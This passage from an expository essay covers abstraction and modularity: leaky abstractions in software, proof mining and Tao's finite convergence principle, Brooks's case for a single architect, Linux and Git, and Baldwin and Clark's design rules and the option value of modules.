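A universal property doesn't guarantee that anything satisfies it. For example, the integers modulo 2 and the integers modulo 3 are both fields, but they have no product among fields. Such a product would be a field $P$ with homomorphisms to both. A homomorphism between fields never sends a nonzero element to 0. Since $1 + 1$ is 0 modulo 2 and $1 + 1 + 1$ is 0 modulo 3, both sums would have to be 0 in $P$. Subtracting one from the other gives $1 = 0$, which is impossible in a field. The proof that products are unique up to isomorphism still holds, but it doesn't show that a product exists. So somebody has to construct an example, although others can start using the property before the construction is finished.

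Someone also has to work out which property to use. The universal property of localisations and Strickland's conditions characterise the same rings, so there is no purely logical reason to prefer either. Buzzard said it wasn't clear to him in advance that Hughes's proof could be adapted to the new conditions.

Eckl's analysis suggests that mathematicians may be able to find such conditions partly by following a general method. In one of his two general strategies, they start from a construction, require that its operations produce every element, and state when two results are equal. Strickland's conditions fit this pattern, since they make every element a fraction and imply that $f(r_1)/f(s_1) = f(r_2)/f(s_2)$ exactly when $(r_1s_2 - r_2s_1)t = 0$ for some $t$ in $S$. Eckl finds similar characterisations for other constructions in algebra. But he described the pattern after Strickland had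 found his conditions, and he worked with objects whose constructions were already known.

The order of events in Lean also bears on whether concepts must come before decomposition. Lau and Hughes divided their work using an interface that later proved unsuitable, and both finished their parts. The problem appeared only when Buzzard tried to put the parts together, and that failure showed what a better characterisation would have to do. Several people contributed to the repair. Massot had noticed the difficulty with the universal property, Strickland suggested the conditions, and Mir made the proof work. Each of them could look at the whole problem for as long as he needed, rather than working on a small question with little context.

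## When the hidden detail is needed again

Hughes's lemma about localisations was hard to use because he had proved it for only one construction. An interface can also fail in the opposite way, by hiding something its users turn out to need. In the earlier example of an email program's address book, the interface guarantees that a look-up returns the most recently saved address. While the entries are on the user's disk, a look-up takes almost no time, so the programmer of the email window may have it look up all 2,000 contacts whenever it opens. If the entries then move to a server and each look-up takes a twentieth of a second, the window takes 100 seconds to open. The address book still meets its guarantee, but someone has to rewrite the window.

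### Leaks in software

In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky claimed that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". One of his examples is SQL, a language for querying databases. A programmer describes the records they want without specifying how to find them. On some database servers, a query for records with $a = b$, $b = c$ and $a = c$ runs much faster than one with only $a = b$ and $b = c$. The third condition follows from the other two, so both queries return the same records. But a programmer whose query is too slow has to study the steps the database takes, which SQL was designed to hide. Spolsky concluded that abstractions save programmers time when they work but don't reduce the time they need to spend learning.

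Jeff Atwood timed a similar leak in *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*. Fetching 48 posts from a database took 827 milliseconds, while fetching only their IDs took 260. His tool, LINQ to SQL, fetched whole posts by default, even when a programmer needed only the IDs.

Spolsky's "all" is probably too strong. An objection on Atwood's *linq to sql* page is that software for arithmetic with very large integers behaves the same whatever multiplication method the processor uses. This is true of the answers but not of the time they take. In the SQL example, too, the answers are right and only the speed depends on the hidden detail. Hiding how a program gets a result seems to be much easier than hiding how long it takes. However, in some of Spolsky's other examples the abstraction fails outright, as when a method for sending messages reliably over the internet stops working because a cable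 is broken.

Spolsky's programmers need something the interface hides, but users also come to depend on details they could have done without. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, states that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody depending on it, whatever the interface promises. For example, a function may return a list of names in no guaranteed order. If the list always happens to be alphabetical, someone will eventually write a program that works only with alphabetical lists. Wright noticed the pattern while maintaining Google's core libraries, where very simple changes caused failures in distant systems. The law is a rule of thumb from experience, and he gave no figures for how often this happens.

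Lean protects theorems from Hyrum's law because users can observe only that a checked proof is valid. Definitions are less protected, since users can often unfold them.

### Letting users influence the implementation

Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought programmers were hiding too much. In *Towards a new model of abstraction in software engineering* (1991), he proposed giving each module two interfaces, one for using it and one for influencing some decisions about its implementation.

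In a talk three years later, Kiczales (1994) described a programmer who builds a spreadsheet from 100 small windows, one per cell. A window system already provides boxes that people can click on and type in, but the spreadsheet will probably be too slow because designers of window systems usually store a lot of information about each window and allow for windows in any arrangement. A design with lighter windows in a regular grid would suit the spreadsheet but might suit other programs less well. In Kiczales's words, the abstraction barrier "locks in but doesn't really hide" such choices. The programmer ends up drawing lines in one large window and writing a private window system inside it.

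Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues (1997), in *Open Implementation Design Guidelines*, showed how little a module might need to reveal. Their main example is a module that stores a set of items and lets users insert, delete and check for items. The best storage method depends on how people will use the set, which the module's programmer can't know. In their second design, the user can describe the expected use when creating a set, such as 10,000 items with few insertions and many checks. The module then chooses a storage method, and the user still doesn't need to know what the methods are. In their third design, the user chooses from a list of three methods.

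The description is optional, and adding it doesn't change the rest of the user's program, so someone else can add it later. But a user who describes the program wrongly may get a slower set than the default, and even a correct description doesn't guarantee the best method. The designs also help only with choices that the module's programmer thought to offer. Kiczales and colleagues support their guidelines with existing systems and small invented examples, not measurements of how much time programmers save.

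### When someone needs the method of a proof

In mathematics, a leak can occur when a later proof needs the method of an earlier proof, not just the statement of its theorem. Mathematicians don't always try to prevent this. Macbeth (2024), in *Algorithm and abstraction in formal mathematics*, quotes Paul Halmos's advice that authors can often leave readers to notice when a proof establishes something more general than its theorem.

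Macbeth's example involves two theorems. The contraction mapping theorem says that, in a suitable space, a map that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor leaves exactly one point where it is. The Lax–Milgram theorem guarantees solutions to certain equations and is useful in the study of differential equations. Their usual proofs contain the same argument, but neither statement mentions it. The argument works for any map $f$ with a constant $\beta > 0$ such that

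$$\beta\, d(x, y) \le d(f(x), f(y))$$

for all points $x$ and $y$, where $d$ is distance. Such a map cannot send two different points to the same place. If $\beta = 1/2$ and two images are within 0.001 of each other, the original points are within 0.002. So if the images of a sequence of points get closer and closer together, the points do too.

Yury Kudryashov noticed this when he formalised the contraction mapping theorem for Mathlib in 2020. He named these maps antilipschitz and proved their basic properties as separate lemmas. When Daniel Roca González formalised the Lax–Milgram theorem two years later, he could replace a paragraph of the textbook proof with one line citing those lemmas, without having to look for the method inside the proof of the contraction mapping theorem.

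This theory takes only a page or two, and Macbeth would not be surprised if people had rediscovered it many times under different names. She points out that abstraction prevents this repetition only if people who need an argument formulate it similarly enough to find the existing version.

Some methods are harder to turn into a lemma. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, evenly spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. In *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007), Tao wrote that knowing the arguments and intuition of ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time, was essential to their work. Citing its theorems would not have been enough, because they had to adapt the arguments from infinite objects to finite ones. Avigad expects, but does not show, that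 methods will turn out to have a modular structure too.

### When a statement hides a number

A leak can also occur when a theorem's statement omits a quantity that someone later wants. A sequence $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ converges if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $N$ such that all terms from $x_N$ onwards are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The words "there is" hide $N$, just as they hid the witness in the definition of divisibility. A basic theorem of analysis states that every nondecreasing sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 converges, but it doesn't give $N$.

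No single $N$ works for all these sequences, even for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For any $N$, some sequence stays at 0 up to $x_N$ and then jumps to 1. Tao looked for something we can say about every such sequence after a known number of terms.

We can divide the first 101 terms into ten windows, from term 1 to 11, from 11 to 21, and so on up to 101. The rises across the ten windows add up to $x_{101} - x_1$, which is at most 1, so the sequence rises by at most 0.1 in at least one window. Since it never falls, all 11 terms in that window are within 0.1 of each other. For example, if the sequence jumps from 0 to 1 at term 45, the window from 41 to 51 fails, but the sequence is constant in the other nine. We don't know in advance which window will work, but it starts at term 91 or earlier.

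If we want longer windows, we can let their length depend on where they start. With windows from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on up to 1,024, the same argument finds an $N$ for which the sequence rises by at most 0.1 between terms $N$ and $2N$. In general, we can choose any function $F$ and ask for a window from $N$ to $N + F(N)$. We set $i_1 = 1$ and $i_{k+1} = i_k + F(i_k)$, and use the windows between these numbers. This proves the finite convergence principle:

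> For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every function $F$ from positive integers to positive integers, there is an $M$ such that every nondecreasing sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ in $[0,1]$ has an $N$ with $N + F(N) \le M$ and $x_{N+F(N)} - x_N \le \varepsilon$.

We can take $M = i_{k+1}$, where $k$ is any whole number that is at least $1/\varepsilon$. This bound depends on $\varepsilon$ and $F$ but not on the sequence, and it can be enormous. If $F(N) = 2^N$, the first four windows start at 1, 3, 11 and 2,059, and the fifth starts at a number with 620 digits. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, we can take $k = 10$, so the bound is $i_{11}$, six terms after that 620-digit number.

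If we allow every $F$, the finite principle is as strong as the original theorem. Suppose some infinite sequence in $[0,1]$ never settled to within $\varepsilon$. Then for each $N$ there would be a later term more than $\varepsilon$ above $x_N$, and we could choose $F(N)$ to reach it. No window would work for this $F$, which contradicts the principle.

The function $F$ lets users of the theorem specify what they need, like the description that Kiczales and colleagues let users give when they create a set. Tao explains that the finite convergence principle underlies Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which divides any large network into a limited number of groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. The usual lemma requires an $F$ that grows exponentially, and its bounds are towers of exponentials. A slower-growing $F$ gives a weaker lemma with much smaller bounds.

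### Recovering numbers from proofs

In the 1990s, the logician Ulrich Kohlenbach began developing proof mining, a way to extract such bounds from proofs that don't state them. It uses Gödel's functional interpretation, which replaces "for every $x$ there is a $y$" with a function that gives a $y$ for each $x$. A later version requires only an upper bound on $y$. Gerhardy explains in *Functional interpretation and the finite convergence principle* that this version can handle some principles for which a computer can find a bound but not the object itself. We can translate a proof one step at a time. If a proof uses a lemma about convergence, the translated lemma leaves $F$ open, and the rest of the proof determines which $F$ we need.

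One of Kohlenbach's examples goes back to a 1955 theorem by Mark Krasnoselskii. In a simple case, a map $T$ of the plane never increases the distance between two points and leaves some point $p$ where it is. We start at any point $x_1$ and repeatedly move halfway to the image of the current point, so that $x_{n+1} = (x_n + Tx_n)/2$. We want to show that the gap $g_n$ between $x_n$ and $Tx_n$ shrinks to 0. For example, if $T$ is a quarter turn about $p$, applying $T$ repeatedly takes us around a circle, but moving halfway each time takes us along a spiral towards $p$.

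Let $d_n$ be the distance from $x_n$ to $p$. Since $T$ leaves $p$ fixed, $Tx_n$ is no further from $p$ than $x_n$ is. By the parallelogram law from geometry,

$$d_{n+1}^2 \le d_n^2 - \tfrac{1}{4} g_n^2.$$

The numbers $d_n^2$ never increase and never fall below 0, so they converge. Their successive differences therefore shrink to 0, and so do the gaps. This proof gives no bound because it uses the convergence theorem, which guarantees that a suitable $N$ exists but doesn't give its value.

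But the proof only compares $d_n^2$ with the next term, so we need the finite convergence principle only for $F(N) = 1$. Suppose that $d_1$ is at most 1. Each gap larger than 0.1 reduces $d_n^2$ by more than 0.0025, so at least one of the first 400 gaps is at most 0.1. The gaps also never increase, because $x_{n+1}$ is $g_n/2$ away from both $x_n$ and $Tx_n$, so $Tx_{n+1}$ is at most $g_n/2$ from $Tx_n$ and at most $g_n$ from $x_{n+1}$. Every gap from the 400th onwards is therefore at most 0.1. For a general $\varepsilon$, about $4/\varepsilon^2$ steps are enough.

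In 2001, Kohlenbach extracted bounds like this for a much larger class of spaces. These bounds depend on $\varepsilon$, on the distances involved and on the shape of the space, but not on which map $T$ we choose. He also showed that no bound of this kind on how fast the points $x_n$ themselves converge is both computable and valid for every $T$. According to *Quantitative results for stochastic processes*, researchers have only recently begun to apply proof mining systematically to probability.

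### Can a stronger interface stop the leak?

If Spolsky is right that every abstraction leaks, people who work behind an interface can never be sure they won't have to learn what is on the other side. A more hopeful reading is that a leak only means the interface left out a useful fact, which someone can add. The mathematical examples mostly support this reading. Roca González could cite the properties of antilipschitz maps, and people who use the finite convergence principle don't have to look at its proof.

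Sometimes the original statement already guarantees that a suitable bound exists. *More or Less Uniform Convergence* (2017) describes such results for classes of sequences. Under some assumptions on the class, if every sequence in it converges, then for each $\varepsilon$ and $F$ a single bound on $N$ works for all the sequences. We can know that such a bound exists without knowing its value.

A stronger interface may still lack what its users need. Specker sequences are nondecreasing, bounded sequences of fractions that a computer can calculate term by term, but no program can calculate how soon they settle. To construct one, list all computer programs, and let $x_n$ be the sum of $2^{-i}$ over every program $i$ among the first $n$ that stops within $n$ steps. If program $i$ stops late, the sequence rises late by at least $2^{-i}$. So if we could calculate when the sequence stops rising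 by that much, we would know how long to wait before concluding that program $i$ never stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every $i$, whether program $i$ ever stops. The finite convergence principle still gives us a window of any length we like, but we can't use it to calculate when the sequence has settled for good.

Finding the right statement to add can also take a new idea. Tao showed that the obvious finite versions of the convergence theorem fail. The statement is trivial if $N$ may depend on the length of the sequence, because we can let $N$ be the last index, and false if $N$ may depend only on $\varepsilon$, because the sequence can jump at the end. He had more trouble with the infinite pigeonhole principle (if we colour the natural numbers with finitely many colours, at least one colour appears infinitely often). In 2008 he corrected a definition in his finite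 version after Jaime Gaspar pointed out a problem. Even the corrected version relies on a condition that we can't state precisely without infinite sets.

Putting every detail in the interface from the start would not help either. The interface of Parnas's Circular Shifter specified an order that nobody needed, which ruled out a better implementation. Number theorists also often leave constants unspecified, which Tao, in *What's new*, calls convenient. In his 2007 essay, he argued that ignoring quantities lets mathematicians reach new kinds of results faster, and that others can make those results precise afterwards.

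This works only if the details are kept. Kohlenbach could extract bounds in 2001 because he could still read the older proofs. If mathematicians had kept only the statement that the gaps shrink to 0, he would have had to prove it again. Hiding a detail is therefore much safer than discarding it. An HCH tree that passes up short answers may discard the reasoning behind them.

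## Conceptual integrity and the single architect

A large system has many interfaces, and its users have to learn several of them together. In an email program, for example, deleting a message might move it to a bin, where the user can still find it, while deleting an address erases it immediately. Both modules meet their interface specifications, and their programmers never needed to talk to each other. But someone used to deleting messages will eventually lose an address.

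Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought most programming systems suffered badly from this kind of disunity. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he blamed it on splitting the design among many people and proposed leaving the design to one person or a very few.

### Brooks's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A system is easy to use only if it has conceptual integrity, meaning that all its parts follow one consistent set of design ideas.
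2. A design has conceptual integrity only if it comes from one mind, or from a very small number of minds that agree.
3. Deciding what users see is separate from deciding how the system produces it, so a few people can do the first job and many people can share the second.

Brooks supported the first premise by weighing the time a new feature saves users against the time they spend learning it, remembering it and searching the manual. In the chapter *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, he called the ratio of function to conceptual complexity the ultimate test of a design. He would therefore leave out a good feature that didn't fit the system's basic concepts. If many important ideas didn't fit, he would scrap the system and start again from different concepts.

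For the third premise, Brooks distinguished architecture, the complete specification of what users see, from implementation, which is how the system works inside. Architecture in this sense is the interface of the whole system. In an example Brooks took from his colleague Gerrit Blaauw, the architecture of a clock is its face, hands and winding knob, so a child who can read a wristwatch can also read the clock on a church tower, whatever mechanism drives it.

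Brooks thought that implementers' work was as creative as the architect's, and that they did it better when somebody else had fixed the architecture. He cited a group at Cornell that wrote a compiler for an existing programming language and decided not to improve the language, because the debates "would have taken all our effort". He also thought that implementers could start before the architects had finished. They can design modules and algorithms once they have a rough idea of what the system will do and firm targets for speed and memory. So even on Brooks's account, people can divide some of the work while the main concepts are still vague.

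### The arithmetic of communication

If each of $n$ people has to coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Five people form 10 pairs, and 50 people form 1,225. Suppose each pair needs to talk for an hour a week. In the group of five, each person then spends four hours a week talking. In the group of 50, each person spends 49 hours, which leaves no time to write the program. New members also need training from people who would otherwise be working. Brooks, admitting that he was oversimplifying, summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", now known as Brooks's law.

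The formula assumes that everybody has to talk to everybody else. Brooks knew this isn't always so, and gave cotton picking as an example of work that needs no communication. Parnas designed his modules so that programmers would need to communicate a little less, but in 1975 Brooks dismissed the idea as a "recipe for disaster". Every programmer on OS/360 was supposed to see all the material, in a project workbook that grew to more than 10,000 pages. Brooks (1995) withdrew the criticism in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, writing that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". If the modules have good interfaces, many of the 1,225 pairs don't need to talk. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to look for good interfaces as well as to keep the group of designers small.

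A small team could not have built OS/360 in a reasonable time. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and Brooks put the total at about 5,000 person-years. He estimated that ten people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, would still have needed about ten years, even if needing to communicate less made them another seven times as productive.

Brooks's solution was the surgical team, an idea he took from Harlan Mills. One programmer, the surgeon, specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design, but the surgeon decides. The other eight members do everything else, such as building tools, preparing test cases, keeping records and editing the documentation. A 200-person project then has 20 surgeons, so there are 190 pairs of people to coordinate instead of 19,900. The surgeons still need a system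 architect above them to keep the whole design consistent. Brooks knew of only one test of such a team, on a small project, and called its results phenomenally good.

### What happened at IBM

Most of Brooks's evidence came from his own experience. He described the night he and two managers decided who would write the specifications for OS/360. The architecture manager had ten people and said they could write them well in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the 150 implementers said his team could write them on time with the architects coordinating, and would otherwise have nothing to do for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the implementers would also finish three months late and their work would be much worse.

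Brooks gave the job of writing the specifications to the group of 150. They finished three months late, and he thought their poor work added a year to debugging. By contrast, he considered separating architecture from implementation a great success on IBM's System/360 computers, where engineers implemented a single architecture in about nine models.

Brooks deserves credit for publishing his own multimillion-dollar mistake, but the story is weak evidence for the second premise. Nobody tried the other plan, so we don't know whether the architects would have finished in ten months. The choice was also between ten designers and 150, so we can't infer much from it about whether one designer is better than ten.

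Brooks illustrates conceptual integrity with Reims Cathedral, which has a unity that most European cathedrals lack. Its guidebook credits the general plan to Jean d'Orbais. Even if he devised it alone, the building's consistency depended on eight generations of builders being willing to follow it, each giving up some of their own ideas.

### Linux and its gatekeeper

Linux, an operating system that thousands of volunteers developed over the internet, looked like a counterexample. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) contrasted the "babbling bazaar" around Linux with the usual way of building important software, in which a few experts work in isolation. He had expected a project of that size to fall apart.

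In a section he added in 2000, Raymond pointed out that Brooks's formula doesn't describe how people communicate on open-source projects. Usually, one to three core developers work with hundreds of volunteers, who test the program and propose changes. The volunteers send their work to the core developers and rarely need to talk to each other. If three core developers all talk to each other and 300 volunteers each talk to one of them, there are 303 lines of communication, compared with 45,753 if everyone talked to everyone. This arrangement suits finding bugs particularly well, because people use a program in different ways and so run into different faults.

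Capiluppi and Adams describe an earlier study of projects on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software, which found almost no correlation between the number of active programmers and output per person. The researchers who did the study concluded that Brooks's law did not apply there, partly because the projects were so strictly modular. But we can't infer from a comparison between projects what would happen if one of them suddenly doubled its staff, since successful projects may attract both more programmers and better ones.

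Raymond tried the bazaar method on fetchmail, a program that collects email from a server. Its best design idea came from a user, Harry Hochheiser, who sent him code for handing the collected mail to the computer's ordinary mail system. Raymond realised that fetchmail no longer needed most of its own ways of delivering mail, and removing them made the program much simpler. He concluded that people could share the work of exploring possible designs as well as the search for bugs.

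He also cited a rare direct comparison. In 1997, a group of programmers took the code of GCC, a widely used compiler, and developed their own version in the bazaar style while GCC's closed group kept working on the original. Within months the new version had better features, and in 1999 GCC's sponsor handed the project to the open group. This is good evidence that an open group can improve an existing program faster, but both groups started from the same code, so it isn't evidence about who should design a new one.

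The usual response is that Linux didn't need an original design. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, took the design from the existing operating system Unix and at first reused code and ideas from Minix, a small system of the same kind. He also acted as gatekeeper for other people's changes. Raymond makes both points himself. He says it would be very hard to start a project in the bazaar style, because volunteers need something they can run and test. In a note to the essay he goes further, writing that "insight comes from individuals" and that any group's work on a breakthrough starts with a good idea in one person's head.

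Linux therefore shows that Brooks overestimated the difficulty of involving many people, but it is much weaker evidence against the second premise. Fetchmail is more informative, because the main idea came from outside the core. Brooks also accepted, however, that new concepts often come from implementers or users, and he wanted the architect to decide which ideas fit together. On this reading, the second premise is about choosing concepts, and hundreds of people could still look for them. But Hochheiser, like the mathematicians who repaired localisation in Lean, could look at the whole problem.

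### One mind or two

In lecture slides on the 1995 edition of the book, Anderson (2000) quotes Brooks as "more convinced than ever" of the importance of conceptual integrity, with a single architect as the most important step towards it. Yet in the same edition Brooks praised companies for giving more power to small teams. One of his examples was Microsoft, where teams of 30 to 40 people owned their feature sets, including the process for defining them. It is unclear how a single architect could control what users see if each team defines its own part of it.

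In *The Design of Design* (2010), Brooks claimed more broadly that one mind produced most great works and two minds produced the rest. *Many hands make more work* (Cook, 2010) lists Homer, Bach, Shakespeare, Edison and the Wright brothers among Brooks's examples. According to UXmatters' *Book Review* (2011), Brooks thought collaboration was particularly helpful for finding out what users need, but insisted that a user interface must be "tightly controlled by one mind".

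A list of famous names is weak evidence for this, because people tend to remember one name even when many contributed. Edison employed a laboratory full of assistants, and many scholars think the Homeric poems grew out of a long oral tradition. The list also leaves out bad designs by single minds, of which there must be many.

Richard Gabriel, a computer scientist and poet, heard Brooks make the argument from art in a 2007 lecture and spent much of the next year writing a reply, *Designed as Designer*. He thought the argument was wrong about how artists work. In the lecture, Brooks had used Filippo Brunelleschi's dome for the cathedral in Florence as one of his examples. But the Florentines had settled the dome's shape about half a century before Brunelleschi began, using a model by Neri di Fioravanti. Brunelleschi's great achievement was working out how to build it, which makes him mainly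 an implementer in Brooks's terms.

### Attempts to define conceptual integrity

To properly test whether many designers produce less consistent systems, we need a way to measure consistency. In his 2010 book, Brooks broke conceptual integrity down into three principles. *Software Conceptual Integrity* (Exman, 2018) gives them along with a rewording by Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, and his co-authors. Propriety means a system has only the functions its purpose requires. Orthogonality means the functions are independent of one another. Generality means people can use a single function in many ways.

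Rick Kazman and his colleagues tried counting a system's basic patterns instead. A consistent system does similar things in similar ways, so it should need fewer of them. The email program at the start of this section would score badly because it has two patterns for deletion where one would be enough. But before anyone can count the patterns, someone has to decide which things are similar.

Exman himself uses linear algebra. He lists a system's functions as rows of a table and its parts as columns, and writes a 1 wherever a part provides a function. This is his example of a cash machine:

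| | Bank account | Checking account | Savings account | Touch screen | Security unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw or deposit cash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculate interest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose operation by touch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encrypt or decrypt message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1s fall into blocks along the diagonal, much like the large numbers in Simon's table of heat flows. The three kinds of account form one module, and the touch screen and the security unit are modules of their own. Exman also requires the columns to be linearly independent, which means we can't get any column by adding multiples of the others. If a designer added a holiday account with the same functions as the savings account, their columns would be identical, and one of the accounts would be redundant.

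This makes part of orthogonality precise, and a computer could check it. But the table for the inconsistent email program would look perfect, with one block for deleting messages and another for deleting addresses. Exman separates conceptualisation, in which designers choose the concepts, from modularisation, in which they group them, and finds that Brooks's principles belong mainly to modularisation. The algebra can therefore help only after somebody has chosen the rows and columns.

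### Jackson's concepts

Jackson has paid more attention to choosing the concepts. In *The Essence of Software* (2021), he treats a concept as a unit of behaviour that has its own purpose and that users can understand without knowing the rest of the program. For example, the purpose of a computer's trash folder is to let people undo deletions. The folder keeps a record of deleted items, and users can delete an item, restore it or empty the folder. Someone who has learned this concept in one program can use it in another if both designers kept to it. A shared stock of familiar concepts might therefore give separate programs some of the consistency that Brooks expected from a single architect.

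Jackson and Santiago Perez De Rosso used this approach to study Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git users often have to save or set aside unfinished changes before switching to another line of work, which links two decisions that ought to be independent. Jackson and Perez De Rosso designed a simpler version called Gitless, in which each line of work keeps its own unfinished changes. Torvalds wrote the first version of Git, but many other people have shaped its commands since, so both sides of the argument about single architects could claim it as an example.

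In *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), Eagon Meng and Jackson applied concepts to code written by language models. They worried that a model asked to add one feature to an ordinary program may break others, and that people can't easily see from the code what the program will do. In their design, each concept is a separate service that never refers to another. The concepts are connected by short rules called synchronisations. For example, one rule deletes an article's comments when someone deletes the article. A model can then write each concept without seeing the others, and a person can read the rules to see how the concepts interact.

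Meng and Jackson illustrated the design with RealWorld, a standard blogging application that programmers use to compare tools. Its published specification already describes articles, comments, tags and followers, so whoever builds it starts with most of the concepts. Like Parnas's experiment with his students, the case study is therefore about dividing the work once good concepts exist, rather than finding them.

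## Design rules, modular products and the organisations that build them

The RealWorld specification defines what an article or a comment is before anyone writes code for it. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, two professors at Harvard Business School, called such a decision a design rule. In their book *Design Rules* (2000), they used the idea to explain how computers, and the industry that makes them, became divided into modules. On the podcast The Innovation Show, Baldwin defined a design rule as a formal, explicit constraint that lets people who did not work on the original design create compatible designs.

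One purpose of dividing a design into modules, according to Baldwin and Clark's *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006), is to allow for an uncertain future. Parnas had planned for changes he could list in advance, whereas Baldwin and Clark asked what modules are worth when designers don't know which of their new ideas will be improvements.

### Visible and hidden decisions

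Suppose one group is designing a light bulb and another a table lamp, and no standards exist yet. The groups can use a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column per decision, to record how their decisions affect each other. A cross means that the decision in its row may have to change if the decision in its column changes.

| | Light source | Base | Socket | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
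| Light source | – | × | | × |
| Base | × | – | × | |
| Socket | | × | – | × |
| Shade | × | | × | – |

If the bulb group widens the base, the lamp group must widen the socket, which may then no longer fit the shade. A different shade may need a cooler light source, which may need a different base, and the cycle starts again. In a passage Avigad quotes, Baldwin and Clark write that modularity reduces this kind of cycling.

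The groups now agree on a design rule: every base and socket will have a 27-millimetre screw thread, and no bulb will use more than 60 watts.

| | Rule | Light source | Base | Socket | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | – | | | | |
| Light source | × | – | × | | |
| Base | × | × | – | | |
| Socket | × | | | – | × |
| Shade | × | | | × | – |

The rule is visible, because both groups have to know it. Everything else about the bulb or the lamp is hidden from the group that doesn't design it. Each group can keep changing its own two decisions until those decisions fit together, without consulting the other group.

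Baldwin and Clark claimed that designers can make any change to a modular design by combining six operations:

- Splitting divides a design into modules, as the two groups did when they adopted the rule.
- Substituting replaces one module with another, such as a filament bulb with an LED bulb.
- Augmenting adds a module, such as a timer between the lamp's plug and the wall.
- Excluding leaves a module out, as when a shop sells lamps without bulbs.
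- Inverting takes something that several modules each contain and turns it into a shared module with its own design rule, such as one charger for many kinds of phone.
- Porting makes a module work under different rules, as an adapter does for a screw bulb in a bayonet socket.

Splitting and inverting both require a new design rule, but the list doesn't explain how designers find a good one.

### What modules are worth

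Suppose a company redesigns a product without knowing whether the new version will be better. Let $X$ be the value of the new version minus the value of the old one, and suppose that $X$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The company tests the new version and keeps it only if $X$ is positive. Its expected gain is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\sigma.$$

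On average the new version is no better than the old one, but the company still gains because it can reject a bad result. People in finance call a right without an obligation an option.

Now suppose the product has $m$ modules and $X$ is the sum of $m$ independent contributions of equal size, one from each module. Variances of independent quantities add up, so each contribution has variance $\sigma^2/m$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If the company can accept or reject each new module separately, its expected gain is

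$$m \cdot 0.4\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}} = 0.4\sigma\sqrt{m}.$$

If $\sigma$ is £1 million, redesigning the undivided product is worth about £400,000, and redesigning it in nine modules is worth about £1.2 million. With modules, the company can keep a better bulb even if the new shade is worse.

Modules also make it easier to try several designs at once. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) considered designers who make several attempts in parallel and keep the best. Two attempts at an undivided product, with the old version as a fallback, are worth about $0.68\sigma$. Two attempts at each of nine modules are worth three times as much, about $2\sigma$, and the designers don't have to talk to each other.

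These figures leave out the costs. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, subtracted the cost of creating the modular design and the cost of each experiment. For example, if designing and testing a new module costs $0.04\sigma$ regardless of its size, one attempt at each module leaves a gain of $0.4\sigma\sqrt{m} - 0.04\sigma m$. The gain is $0.84\sigma$ for nine modules, reaches a maximum of $\sigma$ for 25, and falls to zero for 100. Replacing a module also costs more if it is visible to many others. To change the 27-millimetre thread, manufacturers would have to redesign every bulb and lamp.

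A further assumption is that each module's contribution is independent of the others. This is true only if the designers know how the parts interact and have set rules to handle those interactions. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, describe getting to that point as long and arduous work. Designers have to map the dependencies and find their causes before they can use design rules to remove some of the dependencies.

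Designers can easily miss a dependency that doesn't matter yet. A lamp's 60-watt limit protects the shade from the bulb's heat, but not the bulb from heat that the shade traps. This hardly mattered for filament bulbs, which work at very high temperatures anyway. But LED bulbs contain electronics that wear out faster when they are hot, so manufacturers warn against using many models in enclosed lamps.

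Colfer and Baldwin found ten studies of firms that did badly because they divided their work into modules too early. Ford, for instance, quickly moved the design of whole sections of its cars to suppliers in the 1990s and early 2000s, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. In another case, Chrysler gave a supplier a detailed interface specification for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, and the two firms had to start again. They held regular meetings and spoke by phone every day during the second attempt, which succeeded.

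The formula $0.4\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is therefore a good reason to look for design rules, and might even justify spending a great deal on the search, but it applies only after they have been found.

### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

The bulb and lamp groups had to talk to each other until they agreed on a rule, and could then mostly stop. The mirroring hypothesis generalises this. It predicts that people will have close ties if the parts they work on depend on each other, and few ties if the parts don't. Researchers usually measure ties by whether people communicate, work in the same place or have the same employer.

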